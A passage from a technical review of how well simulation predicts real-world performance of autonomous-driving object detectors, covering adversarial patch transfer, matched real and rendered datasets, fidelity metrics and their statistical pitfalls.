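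Shrestha and colleagues detected no transfer to the physical world, but their upper bound of 13.3% on the physical rate does not exclude the simulated rate of 12.1%. Observing no successes in 21 independent trials would give the same bound at 95% confidence, and would still happen about 7% of the time if the true rate were 12.1%. Distinguishing a physical rate of 6% from a simulated rate of 12% would take roughly 190 independent trials. Photographs of one decal taken on one afternoon would not be independent, so 190 of them would not be enough.

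Laboratory tests can provide some of the control that outdoor tests lack. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes a set-up with life-sized cardboard people, fixed lighting and a digital screen that displays the patches. The tester can switch from a random to an adversarial patch without moving anything. However, the screen emits its own light, so the test leaves out the losses from printing. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a test in which an 18 cm model car was placed in front of projected street and aerial photographs. It reports no AP for this test because there were too few photographs for a reliable figure.

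### Why printed patterns lose their effect

An adversarial patch added to a 2D image can lose much of its effect when it is printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed ones lowered it only to 0.90. The paper attributes this to colour errors in printing and to changes in the scene that alter pixel values from moment to moment. It reports that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, although that figure doesn't show how large the differences were.

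Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen, but restricting a patch to printable colours doesn't necessarily weaken an attack. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then compared a patch restricted to the measured colours with one restricted to an evenly spaced digital set. The printable patch did better on three of six conventional segmentation networks (which label pixels instead of drawing boxes) and worse on two of the four detectors. A tester therefore can't account for printing by subtracting a fixed amount from the attack's measured effect. It is safer to render the pattern in colours measured from an actual print.

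Gloss reduces a pattern's contrast by adding reflected light to its dark and bright areas alike. Suppose the dark areas reflect 5% of the light and the bright areas 50%, a ratio of 1 to 10. Under ordinary clear lacquer, in surroundings that are equally bright on all sides, the ratio shrinks to about 1 to 6 when viewed from straight ahead and 1 to 3 from 70° to the side. A reflection of the sun can hide part of the pattern completely. Liu and colleagues used matte film, which avoids most of this loss, so their physical results may not hold for a glossy car.

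Changes in light are easier to simulate, but the tester has to include enough of them. *RAUCA* (2024) tested a camouflage in the 16 kinds of simulated weather used to design it and in 16 new ones, including a rainy night and a dust storm. Nesti and colleagues found that weather had little influence on their patches, but they had left out night, fog and heavy rain because the networks had not been trained on such images. *R-PGA* (2026) uses reconstructed scenes whose lighting can be changed, so testers could examine a real place under several kinds of light. Its camouflage lowered average AP to 6.8% in CARLA.

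The camera removes fine detail from a pattern. In the aerial study, a decal 2 metres wide covers only about 36 pixels, and detail smaller than a pixel blurs together. Without a full camera model, the simulated pattern may look sharper than it would in a real image, or fainter if the real camera sharpens edges.

Lyu and colleagues list lighting and the distortion of the printed pattern on the car's curved body among the causes of their sim-to-real gap, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

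### What a passed test leaves open

An adversarial pattern that fools a detector in simulation may fail outdoors. A team can check for such false alarms by printing the pattern and testing it there. If a detector passes the simulated test, the result covers only the patterns the team tried and the effects the renderer can reproduce.

The results for BEVFormer-base show how much the choice of patterns matters. In the simulation by Lyu and colleagues, six older patterns lowered its AP from 61.8 to between 55.9 and 60.1. A team testing only these would have found that the detector kept at least 90% of its score. The new camouflage lowered AP to 19.1. Nobody had adapted the older patterns to this test, so the comparison is unfair to their designers, but a defender who downloads published patterns would make the same mistake of using them unadapted.

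Lyu and colleagues also tried a defence, retraining the models on 500 simulated images of the camouflaged car. BEVFormer-base's AP on the camouflaged car rose from 19.1 to 61.5, almost its original score on the plain one. A smaller version's AP rose only from 28.5 to 47.9, compared with 72.1 on the plain car. Both tests used the same simulator and camouflage as the retraining, so they show that a model can learn to recognize one pattern, but not that it would resist a new one.

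Nesti and colleagues tested defences that look for signs of a patch inside the network. Three methods for flagging patched images worked well in most of the ten situations, but all three did poorly in three situations, including the one with the truck. Masking methods, which cover the suspicious area before the network analyses the image, sometimes made the results worse when the patch alone had little effect. A team should therefore also test a defence on clean images and random patterns, because the defence may cause more misses than it prevents. Nesti and colleagues did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, which a determined attacker would probably use.

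A defence can pass because the simulated attack doesn't work. FCA hardly affected YOLOv3 in Unreal Engine, so almost any defence would appear to stop it there. The tester should first confirm that the pattern fools the undefended detector in the same views. Even then, the tester can't detect attacks that depend on something the renderer lacks. If the simulator has no reflective materials, for example, a pattern that shows up only in headlights will look like plain paint in every simulated night scene, and the detector will pass without being tested against the attack.

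## Comparing a detector on matched real and rendered scenes

A tester can find out what a simulator lacks by rebuilding a real scene in it and running the same detector, with the same settings, on both versions. In this matched comparison, each photograph is paired with a rendered image of the same objects from the same viewpoint. A difference in score must then come from the rendering, errors in the copy, or the labels.

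Pairing makes small differences visible, because the detector usually finds the same scenes hard in both versions. With n frames on each side, the standard error of the difference between the two average scores is

√[(σ_r² + σ_s² − 2ρσ_rσ_s) / n],

where σ_r and σ_s are the standard deviations of the scores on real and simulated frames, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of paired frames. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.30 and there are 400 frames of each kind. For unrelated frames ρ is zero, and the standard error is 0.021. For pairs that correlate at 0.8, it is 0.0095. A gap of 0.03 between the averages could easily be chance in the unpaired comparison but is over three standard errors in the paired one.

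### Virtual KITTI, rendered twice

Virtual KITTI pairs five real drives from KITTI with copies rendered in Unity. Gaidon and colleagues left out pedestrians, which are harder to animate, so the copies can't be used to measure how well a detector finds people.

Gaidon and colleagues ran a car detector trained on photographs, joined its boxes into tracks and scored the tracks with multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA). To calculate MOTA, you add up the misses, false alarms and mixed-up identities, divide the total by the number of true objects, and subtract the result from 1. One tracker averaged 81.7% on the real videos and 82.2% on their rendered clones, and another averaged 85.9% and 86.0%. The scores agree partly because the researchers searched, for each pair of videos, for tracker settings that gave high scores on both and a small difference between them. Even so, the first tracker followed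 73.9% of the real cars for most of their time in view, but only 63.9% of the cloned ones.

In *Virtual KITTI 2*, Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020) rendered the same drives again with newer lighting and materials but kept the geometry and the cars' paths unchanged. They then ran one newer detector on both versions and measured how much MOTA changed when they altered the weather or the light.

| Condition | Change in original version (points) | Change in new version (points) |
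|---|---|---|
| Fog | −72.8 | −79.6 |
| Rain | −29.8 | −16.5 |
| Sunset | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Morning | −6.4 | −0.9 |
| Overcast | −4.5 | −0.3 |

The order of the conditions is the same in both columns, but the effect of rain nearly halved and the effect of morning light almost disappeared. After similar tuning, both versions had matched the recordings to within 0.3 points on average on the unaltered clones. A close match in the recorded weather is therefore little help in predicting the simulated effect of other weather. Cabon and colleagues warn that the two versions produce these conditions in very different ways, which makes them hard to compare. Nobody can tell which figure for rain is closer to the truth, because KITTI has no recordings of these drives in rain.

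### Two detectors on five cloned drives

The most direct test of an ordinary camera-based detector comes from the Dutch research organization TNO. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues ran a small and a large version of YOLOv8 on the KITTI recordings and the Virtual KITTI 2 clones. They used versions trained on COCO photographs and did not adjust them to either dataset. They scored detections of cars, trucks and buses, and accepted any box with an IoU of at least 0.25 because finding a vehicle mattered more to them than outlining it exactly. The table gives the average AP per frame.

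| Scene | Frames | Small, real | Small, simulated | Large, real | Large, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01, crowded city street | 447 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 02, road and busy junction | 223 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 06, mostly standing at a junction | 270 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 18, forest road | 339 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 20, motorway | 837 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

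The clones would have supported the claim that the large detector is better, because it scored higher in all five scenes, both real and rendered. They were less reliable for ranking the scenes by difficulty. The forest road was easiest and scene 02 hardest in both versions, but scene 06 ranked fourth of five in reality and second in simulation, for both detectors. The clone scores nearly matched the real ones in scene 02 but were off by 0.15 in scene 01.

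The paper's formula for AP is plain precision averaged over the three classes, but the published counts don't fit it. In scene 01, 46% of the large detector's boxes were correct on the real frames and 80% on the rendered ones, yet its AP was higher on the real frames. The AP scores follow recall much more closely, so they probably come from the usual calculation, which uses a precision-recall curve.

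### Cars without labels and labels without visible cars

The counts for scene 01 also suggest that much of the gap there comes from labelling. These are the large detector's results.

| Scene 01 | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled vehicles | 2,898 | 5,327 |
| Predicted boxes | 5,581 | 4,559 |
| False positives | 3,028 | 913 |
| Missed vehicles | 345 | 1,681 |
| Miss rate | 12% | 32% |

KITTI's human labellers skipped many partly hidden cars, so when the detector found one, the scoring counted it as a false positive. The renderer labelled even cars that were almost completely hidden, and the scoring counted these as misses although a person could hardly see them either. Fokkinga and colleagues had removed all simulated boxes less than 15 pixels wide or high to make the labels more alike, but the size of a box is a poor measure of how visible the car is.

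As a rough calculation, suppose the real street contained the same 5,327 vehicles as the clone. If 1,093 of the 3,028 false positives on the real frames were unlabelled vehicles, the real miss rate would also be 32%. That share, just over a third, seems plausible for a crowded street. The remaining 1,935 false positives would still be twice as many as on the renders, so missing labels probably don't explain everything. The renders also have less clutter that a detector could mistake for a vehicle.

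The pattern across scenes fits this explanation. Both detectors scored clearly lower in simulation only in scenes 01 and 20, where the clone has 84% and 33% more labels than the recording, respectively. In the other three scenes, the label counts differ by at most 16%.

Equal numbers of labels don't guarantee a good match. Scene 18 has 1,413 labels in each version, but the large detector produced 1,022 false positives on the recording and 267 on the clone. Fokkinga and colleagues found that many real objects were missing from the clone. One real frame shows at least five cars, while its cloned counterpart shows three. The virtual camera also appears to point slightly higher than the real one. A team that builds its own pairs should label both versions by the same rule and check the pairs for missing objects before interpreting any score.

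### How many observations a video contains

Eight of the ten paired tests (two detectors in five scenes) showed a statistically significant difference. One of the eight was for the large detector in scene 02, where both averages round to 0.50. The unpaired tests showed only five, which illustrates the benefit of pairing.

The tests treat every frame as a separate observation, though, and neighbouring frames of a video are nearly the same picture. If the real-minus-simulated difference in one frame correlates at r with that in the next, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, n frames carry about as much information as

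n (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones. With r = 0.9, the 223 frames of scene 02 count as about 12, and a tiny difference there is no longer distinguishable from chance. Averaging the differences over blocks of several seconds and testing the block averages would be safer.

Even a correct test of scene 02 would apply only to that stretch of road. For a claim about other roads, each scene counts as one observation, so there are five. The small detector's simulated score minus its real score was −0.15, −0.01, +0.07, −0.03 and −0.11. These differences have an average of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so on a new road the simulated score could well be too low or too high.

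### A Dutch junction by day, at night and in rain

KITTI has no bad weather, so Fokkinga and colleagues also used four 15-minute videos from a fixed camera above a junction in Eindhoven, and labelled 60 frames from each. They rebuilt the junction in Unity from aerial images and 3D building models, and rendered 1,000 frames per condition with vehicles placed at random along the lanes. The real and rendered images share a place, viewpoint and type of weather, but individual frames do not correspond, so paired tests are impossible.

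| Condition | Small, real AP | Small, simulated AP | Large, real AP | Large, simulated AP | Large, real miss rate | Large, simulated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 18% | 20% |
| Day, rain | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 16% | 20% |
| Night | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 22% | 37% |
| Night, rain | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 35% | 33% |

The close agreement in the last row, where the large detector's AP differs by 0.02 and its miss rate by two points, is a coincidence of offsetting errors. Darkness alone lowered the large detector's AP by 0.03 in reality and by 0.17 in simulation. Adding rain at night lowered it by a further 0.15 in reality but raised it by 0.03 in simulation. The small detector shows the same pattern, losing 0.03 to darkness in reality and 0.19 in simulation.

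The large detector's performance therefore falls by a similar amount from a dry day to a wet night in both versions, 0.18 and 0.14, but for different reasons. A developer who relied on the simulation would try to improve detection in the dark, when the real weakness is rain in the dark. The simulation would also mislead an operator who planned to drive only on dry nights, because it predicts that the large detector misses 37% of vehicles in those conditions, while the real figure was 22%.

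The simulated rain mainly made the road more reflective. That may be enough by day, when real rain hardly affected detection either. At night, falling drops and water on the lens may scatter light from headlights and street lamps, which a more reflective road does not reproduce. In the simulated night, the detectors often missed distant cars. Some of those misses may come from the choice of scenes, because the rendered night frames contained 6.3 vehicles on average and the real ones 3.4.

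The real footage has only one video per condition, so the measured effect of rain at night is the difference between one wet night and one dry one, which may also reflect differences in traffic. Filming several nights of each kind would show how much the score varies when the weather stays the same. In the renders, the detectors often missed trucks or classified them as cars. Rendered scores for cars alone were closer to the real ones, although most still differed significantly.

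In both the real and rendered scenes, the detector sometimes misclassified a vehicle in an upper corner of the image as an aeroplane. This supports the modest claim that a failure found in simulation can also happen in reality.

Fokkinga and colleagues also looked for a check that needs no labels on the real images. They plotted the detector's confidence against the vertical position of each box, which indicates distance, and compared the curves for real and simulated frames. The curves differed in most of the KITTI scenes and fitted the junction data poorly. They conclude that nobody has yet found a way to validate a simulation without real data.

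### Same weather, different streets

Other studies compare simulation and reality in the same conditions without matching the scenes. In *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) produced 2.5 million labelled frames in CARLA, with adjustable fog, rain, cloud and time of day. They compared these with BDD100K, a large dataset of real drives labelled by weather and time of day. Within each dataset, they trained three detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. The detectors ranked in the same order in both datasets, and their scores fell in similar ways.

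These results support the general statement that detectors trained in clear daylight do worse at night. They are weaker evidence about testing a particular detector, because the detector tested on SHIFT was trained on SHIFT and the one tested on BDD100K was trained on BDD100K. The direction of an effect could also differ between the two datasets. Fokkinga and colleagues point out that detectors did best under overcast skies in BDD100K, while in SHIFT, Faster R-CNN scored 12% lower under overcast skies than in clear weather.

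A comparison with VIPER, a second simulated collection taken from a commercial video game, shows how much the results depend on the simulator. Sun and colleagues trained the same type of segmentation network on the daytime images of each collection. The table gives the relative fall in score, calculated from their results.

| Collection | Origin | Fall at night | Fall in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Real drives | 57% | 22% |
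| SHIFT | CARLA | 49% | 35% |
| VIPER | Video game | 7% | 11% |

A team with only VIPER would have concluded that night is harmless and rain slightly worse. SHIFT ranks the conditions correctly and nearly matches the drop in performance at night, but overstates the effect of rain. Without the real images in BDD100K, there would have been no way to tell which simulator's results to trust.

Applying filters to photographs is an easier way to simulate bad conditions, but the results also need to be checked against real images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) found that robustness to synthetic image changes did not imply robustness to natural ones. It tested networks that classify whole images, so the result may not hold to the same degree for detectors or for 3D rendering. Filtered and real images can also give matching results.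 In the drone audit by Vinaykumar and Kamasani, for example, the detectors failed both in artificial darkness and at night. Still, a detector that scores well on images with simulated rain needs to be tested in real rain.

### One label map, two pictures

Generating images from existing labels can remove the label problem. In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) took 500 real street photographs from the Cityscapes collection, along with label maps that assign a class to every pixel. They used a generative model to create a new image from each map, so both images in a pair had the same labels. They then ran a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes photographs on both and compared its scores for each pair.

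The correlation between scores on the real and generated images was 0.40. On a larger set of about 15,000 images, with label maps made by another network, it was 0.46. For cars and people separately, it was about 0.7, which Rosenzweig and colleagues call surprisingly strong. A correlation of 0.40 is of little use for predicting results on single images, because knowing the score on the generated image narrows the range of likely real scores by only about 8%. With a correlation of 0.7, the range narrows by about 29%.

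A simple classifier trained on the network's output alone could usually identify whether the input was a photograph or a generated picture, even for classes with similar average scores. For those classes, the network made different mistakes on the two kinds of image, but the mistakes lowered the scores by about the same amount. Labels cannot explain this difference, so it is cleaner evidence of an appearance gap than the KITTI comparison, although it concerns segmentation and a generator from before 2021.

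### Race cars seen by lidar

The most closely matched moving scenes come from a race track. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues, 2023) used lidar recordings of driverless race cars in Las Vegas. Every car logged its position by satellite navigation, so the researchers could replay each run in Unity with a 3D model of the same car. They used 6,000 pairs of lidar scans, a sixth of them for testing.

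The headline figure, a loss of about 14 points, is for detectors trained on simulated scans, but the relevant detector for testing is one trained on real scans. When trained on real scans, PointRCNN had an AP of 52.0 on real scans and 62.5 on simulated ones, at an IoU threshold of 0.7. The simulated test was therefore too easy, and a team that relied on it would have overestimated the detector's performance on real scans.

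One reason is that the simulated scans have less noise and more points on each car, an average of 251 compared with 219 in the real scans. The difference matters most at a distance. The detector's AP on real scans fell from 90 within 33 metres to 16 beyond 67 metres, where noise made the car's shape hard to recognize, while the shape remained clear in the simulated scans.

Label errors again account for part of the gap, this time in the position of the real labels. The positioning data and the scans were not synchronized, and in one frame the labelled box was about 0.8 metres too far back. Even a perfect detection of the 4.88-metre car would have an IoU of only 0.72 with that box, and a slight further error would make it count as a miss. Such errors were more frequent at long range. The true advantage of the simulated test is therefore probably smaller than 10.5 points, but Huch and colleagues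 do not report how much the errors lowered AP. The data also contain only one type of car on a simple track.

### A vendor's near-equal averages

Companies that sell simulators also publish comparisons, usually without matched scenes. Parallel Domain's *Signs of Trust* (2025) reports that one detector trained on real photographs scored a mean AP of 0.643 on real photographs of traffic signs and 0.631 on the company's simulated images. The company takes this as evidence that its simulation reliably reproduces real challenges, but its breakdown of the scores is less favorable to the simulation.

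| Signs | Real | Simulated | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.643 | 0.631 | −2% |
| Stop | 0.695 | 0.644 | −7% |
| Yield | 0.660 | 0.630 | −5% |
| Speed limit | 0.576 | 0.618 | +7% |
| Large | 0.792 | 0.852 | +6% |
| Medium | 0.798 | 0.819 | +3% |
| Small | 0.585 | 0.505 | −14% |

The averages for real and rendered scenes are close because errors in opposite directions cancel. The three types of sign rank in the same order in both, as the company stresses, but the gap between the best and the worst shrinks from 0.118 in real scenes to 0.026 in rendered ones. Testing only in simulation would miss most of the detector's weakness on speed-limit signs.

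Parallel Domain's *Protecting our Most Vulnerable* (2025), a later test on pedestrians, compared three detectors on 245 real frames from Waymo cars and a small set of simulated frames. Averaged over three kinds of score, the gap between real and simulated results was 0.03 for YOLOv8, 0.07 for GLIP and 0.10 for DINO. The summary gives differences in mean AP of 1–3%, but the detailed results list 0.098 for DINO. The difference for YOLOv8 was 0.029 in the opposite direction, so simulation could rank the two detectors in the wrong order if they were less than 0.127 apart on real images. The company acknowledges that the real and simulated sets don't match and says it is working on a pairwise comparison.

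### Newer models

Matched tests of detectors appear to be rare in research from 2025 and 2026. Much of the research instead proposes ways to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, including 76% of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped. The closest recent equivalent tests a vision-language model instead of a detector. Sorokin and Friedl recreated 53 of their rendered car interiors in a real car, with a doll in place of a baby, and asked the model about both versions. In 89% of the comparisons, it was right about both or wrong about both.

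The disagreements were concentrated in a few features. For the driver's emotion, the driver's gender and the presence of a phone, the two versions disagreed only 2% of the time. Luggage in the back and a seat belt over a black shirt caused many more errors. A simulated test of seat-belt detection would need its own check against real images, regardless of how well the two versions agree overall.

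A team with a new detector can run a matched test itself, using the 2,116 public pairs of real and rendered images from the five drives in Virtual KITTI 2. A modern detector can process them in minutes. The team should repeat the test for each new version of the detector, because the gap depends on the detector as well as the renderer. On the same image pairs from scene 06, AP was higher on the rendered images than on the real ones by 0.07 for the small YOLOv8 and 0.03 for the large one.

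## Measuring whether a simulator is faithful for one detector

A matched test gives a team two sets of images and two sets of boxes. To measure how much they differ, the team can compare the images, the boxes, or the parts of each image that influenced the detector's output. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same simulator.

### Why similar images are not enough

Four image scores are common:

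- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the average squared difference between matching pixels.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure.
- LPIPS runs both images through a general-purpose neural network and compares its internal responses.
- Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of two whole sets of images, so it needs no pairs.

*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) uses all four scores to compare generated driving images with photographs. It adds a test with detectors trained on real images, because the scores don't show whether a perception model responds to two images in the same way.

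A higher PSNR means a closer match to the photograph, but the more dangerous of two renders can have the higher PSNR. Suppose a render matches a photograph of 1,242 by 375 pixels exactly, except that it lacks a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide and 30 high, who differs from the background by 20% of the brightness range. Its PSNR is about 45 decibels. A second render includes the pedestrian but is too bright everywhere by 5% of the range, and its PSNR is only about 26 decibels.

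Lambertenghi and Stocco compared such scores with a detector's errors in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024). They used two kinds of network to turn Virtual KITTI scenes into photograph-like images, saved each network at three stages of training, and ran YOLOv3 on the six resulting sets. For one kind of network, images with a higher PSNR had larger detection errors, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35 in the wrong direction. For the other kind, the correlation was close to zero. A measure that used a segmentation network to check how well the translation preserved the vehicles did better, correlating with detection error in the right direction on all six sets, at 0.15 to 0.57.

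Other studies have found image scores more useful. Lindström and colleagues found that all four scores correlated clearly with how well BEVFormer's detections on reconstructed scenes agreed with its detections on the photographs, and LPIPS and FID did best. When they moved the virtual camera 2 metres to the side, FID rose from 52 to 96 as the agreement fell. FID is useful for these shifted views because it needs no matching photographs. All these images came from one renderer, so they probably had the same kinds of flaw in different amounts, which are easier to score than different kinds of flaw.

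An image score is the same for every detector, but detectors can respond differently to the same images. On identical reconstructions, FCOS3D lost more than twice as large a share of its mean AP as BEVFormer, so a single image score cannot describe both losses. *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) reports that FID often correlates weakly or inconsistently with detectors' mean AP, though it studies adding generated images to a training set and so bears only indirectly on testing.

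### Comparing objects in similar surroundings

A more direct approach is to let the detector judge the simulator. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, propose a way to do this without matched pairs:

1. Run the detector on the real and the simulated images, and give each object a score, the IoU between its true box and the detector's box.
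2. Cut a patch around each object, for example 120 by 120 pixels, and mark the area that true boxes cover. Two objects count as similar if the marked areas in their patches have an IoU of at least 0.8.
3. For each real object, collect all similar objects from the real images and all similar objects from the simulated ones.
4. Compare the two collections of scores with the Wasserstein distance. For collections of equal size, this is the average gap between the two sorted lists.
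5. Average the distance over all real objects that have at least one simulated match, and report what share of them do.

That share matters as much as the distance. If only 20% of the real objects have a simulated match, the other 80% are untested, even if the distance is small. The team should also calculate the share of simulated objects with a real match, because a low value means that much of the simulation resembles nothing in the recordings.

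Elmquist and colleagues tried the method on a lab and a hallway with small coloured cones. In the lab, a detector trained on photographs scored almost the same on real and simulated cones, although the simulation had no noise, blur or indirect light. They also compared groups of real lab images with each other to see how much difference to expect without a simulator. For this detector, the real groups differed from each other about as little as they differed from the simulated ones. This is a strong result for the lab, but it covers only part of the data, since about 60% of the cones in one group of images had a match in another group of the same kind, and about 50% had a match when one group was real and the other simulated.

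The method measures similarity using only the true boxes, so a cone in bright light and a cone in deep shadow can count as similar. To test the effect of lighting, a team would first have to sort its images by lighting.

### Comparing each object with its own copy

Sorted lists can match even when the detector finds different objects in the two versions. The instance performance difference of Chen and Negrut, which they used to compare reflectance functions for lunar rocks, avoids this by comparing each object with its own copy:

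IPD = (1/N) Σ |IoU_i(real) − IoU_i(simulated)|,

where N is the number of paired objects and each IoU is that of the detector's best box. The pairing takes some work, because the virtual camera is never in exactly the right place and an object may be visible in only one version. Chen and Negrut's software picks three box centres at random from each image, calculates the shift, rotation and stretch that would map one set onto the other, and repeats this to find the best overall fit.

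Suppose a real scene and its copy contain three pedestrians of the same size.

| Pedestrian | IoU, real | IoU, simulated | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light coat | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Grey coat | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Dark coat | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

In both versions, the average IoU is 0.55 and the detector misses one pedestrian in three at a threshold of 0.5. The sorted lists are identical, so the contextualised comparison would also give a difference of zero if the three patches count as similar. Only the instance performance difference, at 0.50, shows that the simulation reverses the effect of dark coats on detection.

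The drawback of comparing object by object is its sensitivity to trivial differences. Elmquist and colleagues rendered the same drives repeatedly, changing only the camera's pose by about 1° and 1 cm. Although the images were nearly identical, this method gave a clearly larger difference than comparing the distributions. If such small changes make an object's IoU vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, its IoU in two versions will differ by about 0.11 on average (assuming a normal distribution), even with a perfect simulator. A team should therefore photograph some scenes twice and calculate the difference between the two photographs before it judges the simulator.

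The measure also ignores boxes the detector draws where there is no object, so a simulator that causes hundreds of false positives can still get a perfect score. And because it uses the absolute difference in IoU, it doesn't show whether the simulation is too easy or too hard. Reporting the average of simulated minus real IoU as well would show which.

### Four kinds of fidelity

*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) distinguishes four things that can match between a simulated image and a real one. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) lists the weaknesses of matching the input, the features and the output.

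| Fidelity | What has to match | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixels | Small pixel differences that change the output |
| Internal features | Activations in chosen layers of the network | Whether those features affect the output |
| Output | Boxes, classes and scores | The same answer for different reasons |
| Safety consequence | Detection of the objects that matter for safety | Anything that the tester wrongly considers harmless |

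A detector's outputs on a photograph and its render can differ yet have the same safety consequence. In a scene with one car just ahead and another far away, the render is not faithful if the detector misses both cars in the photograph but only the distant one in the render, because the dangerous miss does not show up in the render. If the detector misses the near car in both versions, the render is faithful, even if the results for the distant car differ.

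Cheng and colleagues also prove a lemma that links pixels to output. A detector f is locally robust around a simulated image x_s if every image x′ within a distance ε_r gives nearly the same output:

D_in(x_s, x′) < ε_r  ⇒  D_out(f(x_s), f(x′)) < ε_out,

where D_in measures the distance between images and D_out the distance between outputs. If a real image of the scene lies closer to x_s than ε_r, it is one of these x′, so the detector's output on it is nearly the same too. That is the whole proof.

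The lemma gives photorealism a precise meaning, but it rarely helps in practice because ε_r may be tiny. Adversarial examples show that a change too small for a person to notice can alter a network's output. Simulated images usually differ from photographs by much more, as they did on Shen and colleagues' test track. Outside the robustness bound, the outputs may still agree, but checking this requires running the detector.

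### The KITTI experiment and its calibration

Cheng and colleagues tested their measures on 90 photographs from KITTI. They restyled the photographs instead of rendering 3D scenes, so that both versions would show the same cars. One restyled set imitated the look of CARLA. ControlNet, an image generator, produced the other two, one from the edges in each photograph and one from its depth map. They ran three standard box detectors and counted inconsistent predictions, meaning objects that a detector found in one version and missed in the other. They left out small objects, assuming these were too far away to matter.

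They then tried to calibrate the images with simple filters for contrast, brightness and sharpness, each at five strengths, giving 125 combinations. The table lists the number of inconsistent predictions for the best and worst combinations.

| Detector | CARLA style | From edges | From depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105–123 | 216–231 | 230–240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215–244 | 475–512 | 592–610 |
| SSD300 | 105–130 | 107–117 | 240–256 |

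The choice of generator usually mattered far more than the choice of filter. The exception was SSD300, for which the edge-based images were about as good as the CARLA-style ones. The best filter also depended on the detector. On the CARLA-style images, FCOS was most consistent when contrast was raised by 20%, and SSD300 when it was lowered by 20%, so a team that calibrates a simulator for one detector has to check it again for another.

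These figures overstate what calibration achieves. They compare the best filter with the worst instead of with no filter, so for FCOS on the CARLA-style images, the gain over unfiltered images is at most 18 of 123 inconsistent predictions, and probably less. Cheng and colleagues also chose the best of 125 combinations using the same 90 images on which they report results, and some combinations will have done well by luck. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested the calibration on separate images.

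The totals also combine cases of false confidence (the detector misses a car only in reality) with false alarms (it misses a car only in simulation). A filter that leaves 60 cases of false confidence and 45 false alarms has a lower total (105) than one that leaves 30 and 80 (110), but the second filter is better for a safety claim because it leaves half as many cases of false confidence.

### When one agreeing photograph is enough

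Cheng and colleagues' formal definition of safety-aware fidelity is a weaker test than their experiment. A simulated image meets it if at least one real image that fits the same scene description leads to the same safety-relevant detections. Suppose 100 photographs fit the description "pedestrian crossing 20 metres ahead at dusk", and the detector misses the pedestrian in 70 of them. The simulator always draws the pedestrian in a light coat, and the detector finds the pedestrian every time. Every simulated image meets the definition because the detector also finds the pedestrian in 30 of the photographs. The simulator therefore counts as perfectly faithful, even though the miss rate is 0% in simulation and 70% in the photographs.

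Collecting more photographs makes this problem worse. An image passes if even one photograph agrees with it, so a new photograph can turn a fail into a pass but never a pass into a fail. Cheng and colleagues call checking against a limited set of photographs conservative, which is true under their definition, but it does not protect against the light coat.

The definition does suit the claim that a failure can happen. If the detector misses the pedestrian in a faithful simulated image, then a real image exists in which it misses them too. Cheng and colleagues say themselves that the definition is one-sided, but they also want a clean simulated test to give a strong guarantee about reality, and for that the condition has to run the other way:

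Whenever the detector misses a relevant object in a real image, the simulator can produce an image with the same scene description in which the detector also misses that object.

The test must then include that simulated image, and the scene descriptions must cover the operating conditions. A simulator in which the detector misses every object would also meet the condition, but it could not create false confidence because every test would show misses.

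A team can estimate how often the condition holds from a sample of real misses. It rebuilds each scene in the simulator with the models and settings it normally uses, then counts how many of the misses recur. If 34 of 40 recur, the simulator reproduces 85% of the sample, but with so few cases the share of all real misses it reproduces could be as low as 70% (at 95% confidence). The team can use the other 6 to find what to fix. Scenes in which the detector succeeds can't replace real misses in this estimate, however many there are.

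### Whether the model uses the same evidence

Even matching outputs can mislead. Safaei and colleagues describe a car that steers left in both versions of a scene, in the photograph because of a pedestrian and in the simulated image because of a road sign. The agreement would end as soon as the sign moved. They call their measure of this problem decisive-feature fidelity. The most thorough test of it is in Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, from November, which calculates it as follows:

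1. Run the fixed model on an image x and summarize its output as one number s, such as the steering value or the average probability that a pixel shows drivable road.
2. Search for a small, smooth change to the pixels that shifts s by about 0.1. The search looks for an altered image x′ that minimizes (s(x′) − target)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′), where TV measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and w and λ are weights.
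3. Record how much each pixel changed. This is the counterfactual map, and it is high where the search found the most effective places to alter the output.
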